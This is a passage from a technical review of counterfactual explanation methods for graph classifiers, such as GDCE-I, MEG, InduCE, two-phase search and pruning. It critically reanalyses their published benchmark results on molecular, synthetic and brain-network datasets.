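Bechtoldt and Bender's 2026 extension, GDCE-I, connects the editor to a classifier. It works in five steps:

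1. Run the classifier on the training graphs and train the diffusion model on its predictions instead of the recorded labels. Bechtoldt and Bender call this distilling the classifier into the model.
2. Add noise to the input graph step by step, and store every version along the way.
3. Go back through the stored versions and, at each denoising step, work out random noise that would make the model reproduce them under the original label.
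4. Choose a noise budget τ, start from the version stored at step τ, and denoise it with the recorded noise but the new label.
5. Query the classifier. If the label has not changed, repeat step 4 with a larger τ.

The classifier supplies only labels, so GDCE-I needs neither its weights nor its scores.

The third step uses the Gumbel-Max trick, a way of drawing a random category. For each category, the method adds a random number from the Gumbel distribution to the logarithm of the category's probability, then picks the category with the highest total. This picks each category with exactly its own probability. The probabilities depend on the label but the random numbers do not, so reusing the same random numbers with another label changes the outcome only where the probabilities have changed enough.

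During recording, the outcome is already known, so the method samples noise that would produce it. It draws the largest total, M, from the Gumbel distribution and assigns it to the type in the stored graph. Every other type gets the total −ln(e^−(ℓ+γ) + e^−M), where ℓ is the type's log-probability and γ is fresh Gumbel noise. This total is always below M. Subtracting each type's log-probability from its total gives its noise.

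In a hypothetical example, two pairs of atoms, A and B, each have a single bond in the stored graph. Under the original label, the model gives both pairs the same bond probabilities, and for simplicity the recorded noise is also the same. The new label makes a double bond much more likely for pair A and slightly more likely for pair B.

| Type | Old probability | Recorded noise | Old total | A: new probability | A: new total | B: new probability | B: new total |
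|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bond | 0.10 | 0.40 | −1.90 | 0.10 | −1.90 | 0.10 | −1.90 |
| Single | 0.60 | 0.91 | 0.40 | 0.20 | −0.70 | 0.55 | 0.31 |
| Double | 0.30 | 0.56 | −0.64 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.35 | −0.49 |

Pair A becomes a double bond, since 0.20 is now its highest total. Pair B keeps its single bond. With this noise, a single bond becomes a double bond only when the model gives the double bond at least about 1.4 times the probability of the single bond.

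That threshold depends partly on chance. If the winning total had been 2.5 instead of 0.40, with the same fresh noise for the other types, the double bond would have had to be about eight times as likely, and pair A would have stayed single. Another recording of the same molecule can therefore give different edits. The noise also makes unusual features harder to change, because the less likely a bond in the stored graph is under the model, the more noise it needs to win.

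The replay reproduces the input exactly if the label stays the same, but if the label changes, the edits should appear where the label matters. On Benzene, a dataset in which the label depends on whether a molecule contains a benzene ring, about three quarters of the label changes involved swapping an atom, for example a ring carbon for a nitrogen, without adding or removing an edge. A method limited to editing edges cannot make these changes.

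### Does the recording help?

Bechtoldt and Bender tested the recording by removing it. All three variants in the table use the same trained model, classifier and budget search, on five runs of 100 Mutagenicity molecules. "No recording" adds noise for τ steps and then denoises with fresh random draws, much as GDCE does. "Naive recording" replays Gumbel noise drawn without fitting it to the model's denoising steps. "Fitted recording" is GDCE-I. The ± figures are standard deviations across runs.

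| Measure | No recording | Naive recording | Fitted recording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validity | 1.000 ± 0.000 | 0.996 ± 0.005 | 0.970 ± 0.016 |
| Label also changes in a second classifier, share of all inputs | 0.876 ± 0.027 | 0.858 ± 0.019 | 0.886 ± 0.029 |
| Same, share of successes | 0.876 ± 0.027 | 0.861 ± 0.018 | 0.913 ± 0.029 |
| New label and an acceptable molecule | 0.804 ± 0.025 | 0.832 ± 0.036 | 0.816 ± 0.021 |
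| Edge sparsity | 0.675 ± 0.028 | 0.592 ± 0.033 | 0.657 ± 0.011 |
| Atom types unchanged | 0.923 ± 0.008 | 0.907 ± 0.007 | 0.892 ± 0.009 |
| Bond types unchanged | 0.997 ± 0.001 | 0.995 ± 0.002 | 0.993 ± 0.000 |
| Median noise budget | 11 | 36 | 51 |

The recording is meant to keep the edits small, but on this evidence it does not help. The variant without it changed every label with fewer edits of every kind. For a molecule with 30 atoms and 30 bonds, the averages amount to about 12 edits without recording and 13 to 14 with it. Bechtoldt and Bender treat the variants as roughly equal and put the spread in edit size at two standard deviations at most, but the gap in the share of unchanged atoms, 0.923 without recording against 0.892 with it, is more than three standard deviations.

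The evidence offered for recording is a plot of edit size against budget, where GDCE-I makes the smallest edits at every budget. But a user receives the edit at the budget where the label changes, and recording raises that budget from 11 to 51, by which point its advantage at equal budgets is gone. The search also takes longer. If it raises the budget by one each time, reaching 11 takes 66 denoising steps and reaching 51 takes 1,326, and the recording itself needs another pass through the whole trajectory.

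The only result in its favour is that a larger share of its successes also change the label in a second, separately trained classifier (0.913 against 0.876). The other variant may have more chances to cross the boundary by accident because it makes a new random draw for each budget. However, the difference is little more than one standard deviation and nearly disappears when the comparison counts all inputs. Bechtoldt and Bender also do not report a run without a target label, which would show how many labels change through random rewriting alone.

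Work on images suggests a reason for the small gain. *An Edit Friendly DDPM Noise Space* (Huberman-Spiegelglas, Kulikov and Michaeli, 2023) reports that noise with the ordinary statistics of a diffusion process does not preserve an image's structure when the text prompt changes. Its method therefore builds each noisy version independently from the original image, which makes successive versions differ more and imprints the image more strongly on the recorded noise. *DICE* (He, Han and colleagues, 2024) also samples each version independently, for discrete data such as text and image tokens. It lets the user mix recorded noise with fresh noise, since exact recordings can dominate the result and block the edit. GDCE-I cites Huberman-Spiegelglas et al. as its model but builds each version from the one before it. Nobody has tested whether independent versions would help on graphs.

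The guidance scale made much more difference than the recording. Raising s from 1 to 3 to 5 lifted GDCE-I's validity from 0.740 to 0.970 to 0.998 and edge sparsity from 0.606 to 0.657 to 0.726. The median budget fell from 86 to 51 to 25. The price was chemistry, as the share of successes that were acceptable molecules fell from 0.852 to 0.841 to 0.776. Bechtoldt and Bender chose s = 3 as the compromise. (For s = 5, their text and their table disagree on how often the second classifier confirms the change. The table's figure, 0.894 of all inputs, is slightly better than the 0.886 at s = 3.)

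Most of GDCE-I's performance therefore seems to come from a diffusion model that has learned the classifier's labels, strong guidance, and a search that stops at the first success. The evidence comes from only one dataset and one classifier, and the recording might matter more with others.

### Training, data and the wrong regularities

A diffusion explainer must be trained before it can explain anything. Chen and colleagues trained D4Explainer for 1,500 passes through each dataset, and GDCE-I also needs a new model for every dataset. Bechtoldt and Bender acknowledge that mask-based searches need no such training. They would not recommend their method for synthetic graphs with planted shapes, where there is little realism to preserve and the model needs just as much training.

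Graph size is another obstacle. According to *ProtoGuide* (2026), DiGress stores an entry for every pair of nodes and pads all the graphs in a batch to the same size, so memory grows with the square of the number of nodes in the largest graph. Bechtoldt and Bender removed all graphs with more than 50 nodes, which excluded 242 of the 1,113 graphs in PROTEINS. For TWITTER, whose graphs link the words of a tweet, the full vocabulary of 1,323 words did not fit in memory, so they kept only 238. A brain network with 116 regions has more than five times as many pairs of nodes as a 50-node graph.

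The model also needs many training graphs. *SaGess* (2023) notes that DiGress does very well on small graphs but cannot learn from a single graph, so it cannot be applied directly to one large citation network. GDCE-I trained on 2,377 molecules for Mutagenicity and 39,019 tweets for TWITTER. Its validity with the basic classifier was lowest, at 0.851, on PROTEINS, which had the smallest training set (523 graphs), though the datasets differ in other ways. Nobody has reported a diffusion explainer for a collection as small as the 101 autism scans.

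Even with enough data, staying close to the training distribution does not guarantee a realistic graph or a small edit. On Benzene, GDCE-I changed the label in both classifiers for 86% of molecules, but only 36% of molecules gave a result that also passed the chemistry check. About 11% of the original molecules also fail this check, because the dataset cuts some rings short. On TWITTER, GDCE-I changed 99.6% of the labels and kept nearly all the edges, but replaced about half the words.

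The most serious risk is that the model learns what separates the classes in the data instead of what the classifier uses. Training on predicted labels removes one source of this error. The PROTEINS classifier is right on only 63% of test graphs, so its predictions differ from the recorded labels on more than a third of them. But a generator trained on predicted labels still learns differences between the two groups of graphs that the classifier ignores. Suppose a classifier responds only to nitro groups, and most training molecules with a nitro group also contain chlorine. The generator would tend to remove both. The final query would confirm that the label changed, but the explanation would include a chlorine atom that played no part in the prediction.

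Bechtoldt and Bender's test on real molecules cannot rule this out. They took 116 molecules that contain a nitro group on a benzene ring and that their classifier labelled mutagenic. GDCE-I changed the label of 115, and 93% of its counterfactual graphs altered the nitro-bearing ring, in one case by replacing the nitro group with a sulphur-based one. But the classifier's rule coincides with the pattern in the data, since 87% of molecules with this structure are mutagenic and the classifier labels 95% of them so. A generator that had learned only that pattern would pass the same test. The Benzene dataset has the same problem, since one of its two classifiers is right on every test molecule. A better test would use a classifier known to rely on an irrelevant feature, because a faithful explainer would have to edit that feature and leave the nitro group alone.

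Stopping at the smallest successful budget limits unneeded edits but does not eliminate them. GDCE-I returns the first graph with the new label and does not try to undo its edits one by one, whereas ATEX-CF and the two-phase search do.

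## Methods that combine learning with search

RSGG-CE and GDCE-I are generators, but both query the classifier for every new graph, RSGG-CE while adding edges and GDCE-I while raising the noise budget. The two-phase search has a variant that learns a little in advance, drawing edges using weights counted from labelled graphs. Search and generation are therefore two ends of a range. The table orders seven methods roughly by how much preparation they do before receiving the input.

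| Method | Prepared once | Done for each new input |
|---|---|---|
| Two-phase search | Nothing | Random edits, then undoing, with queries throughout |
| MEG | Nothing | Trains an agent that chooses edits |
| Weighted two-phase search | Edge weights from labelled graphs | The same search with weighted draws |
| InduCE | A policy that ranks possible edits | Up to 15 edits, with a query after each |
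| RSGG-CE | A network that gives edge probabilities | Samples edges and queries until the label changes |
| GDCE-I | A diffusion model of the classifier's labels | Denoises with a growing noise budget until the label changes |
| CLEAR | An encoder and a decoder | Decodes a graph, with one query to check it |

### Choosing edits by trial and reward

MEG and InduCE both use reinforcement learning. At each step, an agent receives the current graph (the state), makes one edit (the action) and receives a number (the reward). The reward should rise as the classifier's prediction moves away from the original label and fall as the graph moves away from the input. Training makes the edits that led to high rewards more likely. It needs no gradient through the edits, so every edge in the agent's graphs is either present or absent, which avoids the rounding problem of soft masks.

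Numeroso and Bacciu (2021), in *MEG*, applied the idea to molecules. An action attaches a new atom, adds or strengthens a bond, or weakens or removes one. The program discards any action that breaks the valence rules, so every candidate is a valid molecule. For a classifier, the reward is

R = −α · p + (1 − α) · K

Here p is the probability of the original label and K is the similarity to the input. If α = 0.5 and p starts at 0.99, the unchanged molecule scores 0.005. An edit that cuts p to 0.01 at a similarity of 0.8 scores 0.395, so unlike CF-GNNExplainer's loss, the reward does not favour the unchanged input. Numeroso and Bacciu write that MEG uses only the classifier's inputs and outputs, but in their experiments K also compares the classifier's internal vectors for the input and edited molecules.

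Each agent trained for 3,000 epochs on episodes only one edit long, so there was no sequence of edits to learn. A molecule with 25 atoms and 25 single bonds allows 900 ways to add, remove or change a bond, and 225 ways to attach a new carbon, nitrogen or oxygen atom. Valence rules forbid many of these edits. Trying all the rest would take fewer queries than the training, assuming at least one query per epoch, and would be certain to find the best single edit. Reinforcement learning is more useful when the answer needs several edits and there are millions of combinations.

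One of Numeroso and Bacciu's explanations changed a prediction from toxic to non-toxic by adding a single carbon atom, and a chemist can judge whether that is believable. In another pair, removing a sulphur atom from one compound lowered its predicted solubility in water, and adding one to a different compound also lowered its predicted solubility. They take this as a sign that the model may be untrustworthy, but the effect of an atom can depend on what surrounds it, so the two predictions need not conflict.

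MEG carries over nothing it learns from one molecule to the next, so it is a search method despite its learning algorithm. Prado-Romero and colleagues note that the chemistry built into its actions restricts it to molecules.

### InduCE: one policy for many nodes

InduCE explains a classifier's labels for single nodes. Its state describes every node within four steps of the target node by its original features, number of neighbours, current predicted label, and the classifier's uncertainty about that label. The policy can delete any edge in this neighbourhood or link the target to any node in it. A graph attention network uses the state to score each permitted edit, and the scores are converted to probabilities.

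During training, the method samples edits from these probabilities until it changes the target's label or reaches 15 edits, then updates the policy. For a new node, it makes the most probable edit at each step and queries the classifier after each one. Verma and colleagues call this the inductive version. They also tested a version that trains a separate policy for each node, which makes it a search method like MEG.

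(The printed reward cannot be the one they used. It is 1/(log p + β · d), where p is the probability of the node's true label, d the number of edits and β is 0.5. After one edit it is about 45 at p = 0.62 and about −92 at p = 0.60, so it punishes the edits it should encourage.)

Verma and colleagues compared both versions with two mask methods on synthetic graphs whose target nodes belong to planted cycles, grids or house shapes. Each cell gives validity, the average number of edits and the inference time for the whole test set. The percentages imply test sets of 72, 129 and 76 nodes.

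| Method | Tree-Cycles | Tree-Grid | BA-Shapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CF-GNNExplainer | 51%, 1.05, 1,296 s | 90%, 1.37, 2,383 s | 63%, 1.31, 3,964 s |
| CF² | 24%, 4.18, 166 s | 2%, 5.50, 250 s | 76%, 4.10, 2,566 s |
| InduCE, one policy per node | 100%, 1.01, 66 s | 100%, 1.02, 332 s | 100%, 1.30, 6,546 s |
| InduCE, shared policy | 100%, 2.31, 4 s | 100%, 4.67, 18 s | 97%, 4.37, 68 s |

The shared policy was 58 to 297 times as fast as CF-GNNExplainer and 14 to 38 times as fast as CF². The speedup stated in the text, "up to 79 times", matches neither range. These comparisons exclude the time spent training the shared policy, which is significant when the test set has only 72 nodes.

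Sharing a policy across nodes leads to larger edits. Nearly every node in the two tree datasets had a one-edit answer, which the per-node policies found, while the shared policy used 2.3 and 4.7 edits on average. In Tree-Cycles, random deletions changed every label with 3.2 edits, so the shared policy saved less than one edit by comparison. It did choose better edges, since 97% of its edits lay in the planted shape, compared with 67% for random deletions.

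Sharing a policy across nodes reduced validity much more on real graphs. In a citation network of 169,343 papers, the per-node policies changed the label of every test node with a single edit, while the shared policy succeeded on 21% with up to 15 edits. On a network of Amazon products, sharing reduced validity from 47% to 7%. The synthetic datasets suit a shared policy because their target nodes sit in copies of the same few shapes, so a rule learned on one copy works on the others. The citation network has 40 subject areas, and the shared policy trained on only ten papers from each.

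The shared policy also depends heavily on its inputs. On BA-Shapes, validity was 97% with all four kinds of node information but 32% with only the original features and the uncertainty.

Edge additions helped the shared policy most. When it could only delete edges, its validity fell to 64%, 84% and 59% on the three synthetic datasets, while the per-node policies stayed at 93% or above. Verma and colleagues also let CF-GNNExplainer add edges. It then failed on every node of the two tree datasets and averaged 6,315 edits on BA-Shapes. They attribute these results to the mask, which the method learns all at once without measuring what each edit contributes after the others. XPlore later showed that a mask can handle additions, although it also makes a very large number of edits on some datasets.

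Adding an edge can change a node's predicted label without changing the structure that determines its true label. In one Tree-Cycles example, InduCE linked a node in a six-node cycle to another node. The cycle stayed intact, but the classifier no longer predicted that the node was in a cycle. The explanation uncovered a flaw in the classifier, as Verma and colleagues note, but a reward for changing the label cannot distinguish this edit from one that breaks the cycle.

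InduCE returns all the edits it makes without checking whether any can be undone. On Tree-Grid, trying to undo each edit would take about five more queries per node and might remove many of the unnecessary ones.

### Undoing another method's edits

The backward phase of the two-phase search does this regardless of how the edits were produced. It needs only a graph with a new label and a list of its differences from the input.

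Many methods leave plenty of unneeded edits for pruning to remove. Villia and colleagues score minimality as the share of subsets of the edits that leave the original prediction unchanged, so an explanation with no unneeded edits scores 1. On four synthetic datasets, GIST scored between 0.24 and 0.46, and RSGG-CE scored between 0.44 and 0.74. A score of 0.24 means that about three quarters of the subsets of GIST's edits would also change the label. Pruning gains little when a method proposes few edits, as ATEX-CF does.

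In their study of brain networks, Abrate and colleagues tested the backward phase on proposals from two other sources, lookup of the nearest real scan and a variant of their clique-based search. The variant ranks the brain's lobes by density, then removes cliques from dense regions and adds them to sparse ones.

Running the backward phase after lookup produced counterfactual graphs much closer to the input than those of the other methods, including the earlier edge-by-edge search. The combination took only slightly more queries than lookup alone, but lookup already needed the most queries because it compares the input with every scan in the other class. The backward phase made little difference when it followed the clique-based edits.

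The clique-based counterfactuals seem likely to be less robust, although Abrate and colleagues suggest the opposite. They call a counterfactual robust if small changes do not alter its label, but the backward phase stalls when undoing edits brings the old label back. The starting point is a more natural explanation for the difference. A real scan from the other class may lie far beyond the decision boundary, which leaves room to undo many edits, while the clique-based search stops as soon as it crosses the boundary.

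Their classifier also limits what the edits can explain. It compares scans by Laplacian eigenvalues, as GIST's style term does, so it has no information about which lobe an edge belongs to. According to one explanation, a patient would have been classified as typically developed with less activation in the frontal lobe. The explanation names that lobe more because the search made its edits there than because of anything the classifier measured, and each method changed different regions for this patient.

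### Propose, then prune

Any of the methods so far can supply the first step of a general recipe:

1. Propose a changed graph and query the classifier. If the label is the old one, propose another.
2. List the edits that separate the proposal from the input. If the generator renumbers the nodes, as CLEAR does, match them first.
3. Undo one edit and query. Keep the change if the new label remains, and otherwise restore the edit.
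4. Go through the remaining edits again until a full pass undoes nothing.

Every graph that step 3 accepts has the new label and is one edit closer to the input, so the user can stop at any time with a valid answer that needs no more edits than the proposal. With m edits, one pass takes at most m queries. If each pass undoes only one edit, the total can reach m(m + 1)/2, which is 15 queries for five edits but about 500,000 for a scan 1,000 edits away. Undoing several edits at once, as Abrate and Bonchi do, matters most for such distant proposals.

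Pruning can also correct the output of a generator that has learned the wrong pattern. In the earlier example, a generator removes a chlorine atom along with the nitro group that the classifier responds to. A single query to the classifier shows that restoring the chlorine does not undo the change in prediction.

The result may not be the smallest edit, even when the proposal contains it. Suppose the triangle test is again applied to two triangles that share an edge, and the proposal removes the shared edge and one outer edge from each triangle. If the search restores the two outer edges first, it ends with one edit. If it restores the shared edge first, it gets stuck with two. Repeating the pruning in different orders or from different proposals, and keeping the smallest result, makes finding the smallest edit more likely but can't rule out a smaller one that no proposal led to.

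For some classifiers the result may not be minimal. Suppose the label depends on whether the number of edges is odd, and the proposal removes three edges. Undoing any one removal restores the old label, so the search stops at three, although removing just one edge would have changed the label.

*RACE* (Yao and Zhao, 2026) studies graphs with several kinds of edge, such as papers linked by shared authors or shared keywords. For some nodes, deleting one kind of edge changed the label a trained network predicted, but deleting every kind did not. The method first tries every combination of kinds, which is exact and takes little compute for up to ten kinds, and picks the one that changes the label with the fewest deletions. It then restores the deleted edges one at a time, in repeated passes, as long as the new label holds. The method guarantees only that no single remaining deletion can be undone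 without losing the new label, and it marks answers where the query budget ran out before this check was complete.

The gains over a version of CF² adapted to such graphs were small. The share of changed labels rose from 45.8% to 48.4% on a citation graph and by about one percentage point on two others, with slightly fewer deletions. For at least two thirds of the nodes, no combination of kinds changed the label, and the method fell back on a gradient-guided mask.

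Pruning makes counterfactuals less plausible because it removes every edit that isn't needed to change the prediction. When CLEAR adjusts a second community to keep a graph causally consistent, that adjustment doesn't affect the prediction, so pruning would reverse it. Pruning can also turn a real molecule found by lookup into a hybrid that cannot be synthesized. The search can also require the molecule to pass a valence check before accepting an undo, but then it gets stuck more easily. For example, if a proposal moves an atom's only bond from one neighbour to another, undoing the addition leaves the atom detached, and undoing the deletion gives it one bond too many. Only undoing both edits together works, which a search that tests one edit at a time never tries.

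## Which edits are smaller and more reliable

Pruning improves any proposal, but a good proposal needs less pruning. Two studies compared searches with trained generators on the same classifier and graphs, measuring how often each method changed the label and how many edits it made. In both, searches made the smallest edits. The generators did best on molecules and sentences where a short search often failed, but their edits there equalled 40% or more of the graph's edges.

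### The survey experiment

Prado-Romero and colleagues tested six published methods, along with dataset lookup and random editing, on the April 2023 version of one software platform. RSGG-CE, D4Explainer and GIST came later, so CLEAR is the only generative method in the test. Each of the three datasets had its own classifier. A program that is always right checked for cycles in 500 synthetic graphs with 32 nodes each (Tree-Cycles). A simple rule about certain brain regions labelled the 101 autism scans (79% correct), and a four-layer graph neural network labelled 2,039 molecules from BBBP, the blood–brain barrier dataset (86% correct).

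Each cell gives validity, then the average number of edits. The random editor flips a fixed share of all node pairs without querying the classifier.

| Method | Tree-Cycles | Autism | BBBP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random editing (5% setting) | 0.55, 92 | 0.00, 618 | 0.85, 31 |
| Dataset lookup | 1.00, 50 | 1.00, 1,012 | 1.00, 28 |
| Two-phase search | 0.96, 57 | 1.00, 9.9 | 0.00, 0 |
| Weighted two-phase search | 0.59, 72 | 1.00, 11.8 | No result |
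| MMACE | – | – | 0.40, 11 |
| CF² | 0.47, 32 | 0.46, 655 | 0.85, 26 |
| MEG | 0.53, 160 | No result | 0.51, 269 |
| CLEAR | 0.53, 80 | 0.47, 1,740 | 0.87, 27,056 |

The difference is clearest on the scans, where two-phase search changed every label with about ten edits, while CLEAR changed fewer than half with about 1,740, even though a scan has only 656 edges. The classifier is a simple rule, which is easier to search against than a neural network would be, but random editing made 618 edits per scan and never changed a label. Two-phase search edited only connections, which rules out Prado-Romero and colleagues' suspicion that the boundary between the classes lies in node and edge features instead. The rule probably compares edge counts in two sets of regions, like Abrate and Bonchi's Contrast Subgraphs classifier, and random additions raise both counts together.

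On the other two datasets, random editing did about as well as most of the published methods, and the survey concludes that researchers should always include it as a baseline. The advice is sound, but the scores reflect the classifiers more than the methods. As in RSGG-CE's tests, CF² evidently deleted nearly every edge, since it made 31.5, 655.5 and 25.7 edits on graphs that average 31.5, 655.6 and 26.0 edges. Its validity on Tree-Cycles matches the share of graphs with a cycle, 0.474. CLEAR and MEG both scored 0.53, close to the share of trees, 0.526.

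The molecules follow the same pattern. Random editing scored 0.85, 0.86 and 0.85 at its three strengths, CF² 0.85 and CLEAR 0.87. When such different kinds of damage produce the same score, the likeliest reason is that the classifier gives almost any wrecked molecule the same label. The random editor made 31 edits to molecules with 26 bonds, so its outputs were wrecks too. (It also edited more than its description implies. Flipping 5% of the pairs in a 32-node graph takes about 25 edits, and the survey reports 92.)

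CLEAR's 27,056 edits per molecule would need a graph of at least 234 nodes, about ten times the size of the average input. The survey trained CLEAR for only five passes through the molecules, which may partly explain the large number of edits.

Two poor scores for searches probably come from the software. The first is MMACE's. *GRETEL* (Prado-Romero and Stilo, 2022), which introduced the platform, had already reported the same figures for MMACE on these molecules and attributed the low validity to a bug in its original code. The survey repeats the figures without mentioning the bug and interprets them as a sign that explainers for molecules need more domain knowledge.

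The second is the two-phase search's 57 edits on Tree-Cycles. In the 2022 test, the synthetic graphs had 300 nodes and about 307 edges. The search ended 570 edits from the input, while an unrelated graph from the dataset was 572 edits away. So in both versions, the search kept almost nothing of its input. On the scans, the same software made 9.9 edits, close to Abrate and Bonchi's original results, so the fault seems to be in how it handles these synthetic graphs.

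### Seven datasets in 2026

Villia and colleagues published the second comparison in 2026. They included the newer generators and retrained every method on the same data splits. Four of the seven graph-classification datasets are synthetic. In BA-2Motifs, a random 20-node graph carries either a five-node cycle or a "house", which is a square with a triangle on top, and the label identifies which one. BA-2Motifs-3Classes removes one edge from the motif in a third of the graphs and labels these as a separate class. BA-3Motifs adds a five-node clique as a third class, and BA-4Motifs adds a four-node clique as a fourth. The real datasets are BBBP and two collections of sentences represented as graphs of linked words, Twitter and Graph-SST5, labeled by sentiment.

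The generators in this table are RSGG-CE, GIST and D4Explainer. The search methods are CF², GCFExplainer (which looks for graphs that are counterfactuals for many inputs at once) and the bounded search the study calls "Random", which is limited to two deletions and two additions. Each cell again gives validity and the average number of edits.

| Dataset | Bounded search | GCFExplainer | CF² | D4Explainer | RSGG-CE | GIST |
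|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BA-2Motifs | 1.00, 1.0 | 1.00, 4.3 | 0.79, 5.1 | 0.88, 36.7 | 0.96, 8.5 | 0.57, 29.6 |
| BA-2Motifs-3Classes | 1.00, 1.0 | 1.00, 1.4 | 0.49, 1.8 | 1.00, 1.0 | 1.00, 8.4 | 0.73, 29.9 |
| BA-3Motifs | 1.00, 1.3 | 1.00, 1.0 | 0.68, 12.9 | 1.00, 8.4 | 0.76, 8.4 | 0.70, 31.4 |
| BA-4Motifs | 1.00, 1.2 | 1.00, 1.0 | 0.61, 6.8 | 1.00, 5.8 | 1.00, 4.3 | 0.79, 31.1 |
| BBBP | 0.65, 1.6 | 1.00, 16.8 | 0.22, 2.1 | 0.90, 10.5 | 0.34, 4.7 | 0.38, 28.0 |
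| Twitter | 0.44, 1.4 | 1.00, 18.3 | 0.01, 1.6 | 0.82, 8.2 | 0.38, 7.9 | 0.79, 32.4 |
| Graph-SST5 | 0.54, 1.4 | 1.00, 17.2 | 0.06, 2.2 | 0.86, 9.0 | 0.45, 8.7 | 0.80, 25.7 |

On the synthetic graphs the bounded search changed every label, nearly always with a single edit. Apart from one tie by D4Explainer, no generator came close. RSGG-CE used four to eight times as many edits as were necessary, and GIST made about 30 on graphs that have 25 to 27 edges. (On BA-3Motifs and BA-4Motifs GCFExplainer has a lower average than the exhaustive search, which should be impossible if the two make the same kinds of edit and the search tries the smallest sets first. GCFExplainer can also add and remove nodes, and this may account for the difference.)

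On real data, the bounded search's validity fell to between 0.44 and 0.65. It stops at four edits and ran out of time on some graphs. D4Explainer, a generator, changed the label of 82% to 90% of these graphs with eight to ten edits, which is the best evidence for a generator in either study. GCFExplainer, a search, changed every label but needed 17 or 18 edits.

RSGG-CE's validity fell from 0.96 on BA-2Motifs to 0.34 on BBBP. The bounded search solved 65% of the BBBP molecules, so RSGG-CE failed on at least 31% of them even though an answer within four edits existed. Villia and colleagues trained RSGG-CE for 30 passes and used only four numbers to represent each atom, and a larger model might do better.

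Edit sizes also depend on how many counterfactual graphs a method returns per input, because the table uses the best one. On BA-4Motifs, D4Explainer's first success took 22.9 edits on average and its best took 5.8, while GCFExplainer's first took 29.7 and its best took 1.0. RSGG-CE and GIST return a single graph. If the table used each method's first counterfactual, RSGG-CE would have smaller edits than D4Explainer on six of the seven datasets.

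The study compares three methods for changing node labels, and a search method, CF-GNNExplainer, did best on three of the four graphs. It learns a mask for each node, and it changed every label on BA-Shapes and on the citation networks Cora and PubMed with 1.1 to 2.7 edits. D4Explainer changed 53% of the labels on BA-Shapes with 35 edits, and the study gives no result for it on the citation networks. On Tree-Cycles, where a node's label shows whether it lies in a cycle, D4Explainer changed every label with 1.3 edits, while CF-GNNExplainer changed 39%. This may be because CF-GNNExplainer only deletes edges, which can take a node out of a cycle but cannot put one in.

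### A learned proposal with a short search

Villia and her group also tested their own hybrid method, DR-CFGNN, on the same seven datasets in *A Completion-Aware Framework for Impactful Counterfactual Explainability in Graph Neural Networks*. An existing explainer first finds the part of the graph that the prediction most depends on, and the method deletes a few edges from that part. A network trained once on many graphs then scores every absent edge by how well it would fit the target class. The method samples combinations of the highest-scoring additions, queries the classifier on each resulting graph, and ranks those that change the prediction by a score that rewards a large fall in confidence and penalises larger edits.

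On BBBP, DR-CFGNN changed 81% of the labels with 3 edits on average, compared with 10.5 edits for D4Explainer. On the synthetic data it needed 1.2 to 1.8 edits. It did worse on sentences, changing 42% of the labels on Twitter and 48% on Graph-SST5 with about four edits, while the bounded search changed slightly more (44% and 54%) with 1.4 edits. A trained proposer therefore helped on molecules, but on sentences it did no better than trying every small edit.

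### Averages that leave out the failures

In the Twitter row, CF² made only 1.6 edits per explanation, but it explained about seven of the 692 test sentences. Villia and colleagues average the number of edits only over the graphs a method solves, as most papers do, so a method that solves only the easy graphs looks concise.

Ranking methods by average edit size can favor one that solves only the easier cases. Suppose six molecules in ten need one edit and the other four need eight. A method that solves only the first six, with one edit each, averages 1.0 edits. A method that solves all ten with the fewest possible edits averages 3.8, so it ranks lower despite doing at least as well on every molecule. De Sanctis and colleagues make the related point that XPlore, their gradient-guided search, has more varied similarity scores because it finds more counterfactuals, including some for harder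 graphs.

The 2026 figures are direct evidence that RSGG-CE solved mostly easy molecules. Among its successes on BBBP, the classifier's confidence in the original label fell by only 0.12 on average. With two labels, that confidence must end below 0.5, so it started below 0.62 on average, which means the classifier was already undecided about these molecules. For D4Explainer the average fall was 0.85, so the starting confidence averaged at least 0.85. RSGG-CE's 4.7 edits and D4Explainer's 10.5 therefore come from different molecules and aren't directly comparable. RSGG-CE's edit count can be more meaningfully compared with that of the bounded search, which solved nearly twice as many molecules with a third of the edits and an average fall in confidence of 0.39.

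The survey's software has the opposite problem, because it counts failures as zero edits. On BBBP the two-phase search returned every molecule unchanged, and the results record this as an average of 0 edits, the best in the column. If MMACE's failures were also unchanged inputs, its average of 11 edits per molecule would become 28 per success, the same as lookup.

How failures are counted affects RSGG-CE's published result on the autism scans, an average of 235 edits at a validity of 0.603. RSGG-CE returns the input when it fails, and its developers used the same platform. If the failures entered the average as zeros, the successes took about 390 edits each. Neither counting failures as zeros nor leaving them out is enough by itself. A study could instead report, for each number of edits, the share of all test graphs solved within that number, or compare sizes only on graphs that both methods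 solved. Neither study does so.

### Small edits in the wrong place

In BA-2Motifs, one edit is enough to change the true class of any graph. Deleting the edge that the square and triangle of a house share leaves a five-node cycle, and adding a chord to the cycle makes a house. Villia and colleagues measure motif proximity, the share of a method's edits that touch at least one node of the motif. They also report minimality, the share of subsets of the edits that leave the label unchanged. Each cell in the table gives minimality and then, for the synthetic data, motif proximity.

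| Dataset | Bounded search | GCFExplainer | CF² | D4Explainer | RSGG-CE | GIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BA-2Motifs | 1.00, 0.60 | 0.55, 0.45 | 0.38, 0.59 | 0.40, 0.44 | 0.73, 0.32 | 0.46, 0.27 |
| BA-2Motifs-3Classes | 1.00, 0.24 | 0.50, 0.40 | 0.42, 0.59 | 0.50, 0.39 | 0.44, 0.26 | 0.28, 0.27 |
| BA-3Motifs | 1.00, 0.60 | 0.50, 0.53 | 0.44, 0.60 | 0.40, 0.41 | 0.63, 0.27 | 0.36, 0.31 |
| BA-4Motifs | 1.00, 0.65 | 0.50, 0.57 | 0.29, 0.97 | 0.39, 0.42 | 0.74, 0.27 | 0.24, 0.30 |
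| BBBP | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.89 | 0.73 | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| Twitter | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| Graph-SST5 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.79 |

A small edit that changes the prediction may not change the motif that defines the class. The bounded search changed the prediction for every BA-2Motifs graph with a single edit, but 40% of these edits did not touch the motif. On BA-2Motifs-3Classes, 76% missed it. The search stops at the first edit that works, so edits inside the motif may work too. But although the classifier is 98% accurate on BA-2Motifs, altering an edge in the random part of the graph can also change its prediction. On BA-3Motifs, the bounded search needed an average of 1.3 edits per graph, fewer than correct edits would require. Turning a five-node clique into a house takes four deletions, so correct edits would average about two per graph if the three classes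 were equally common.

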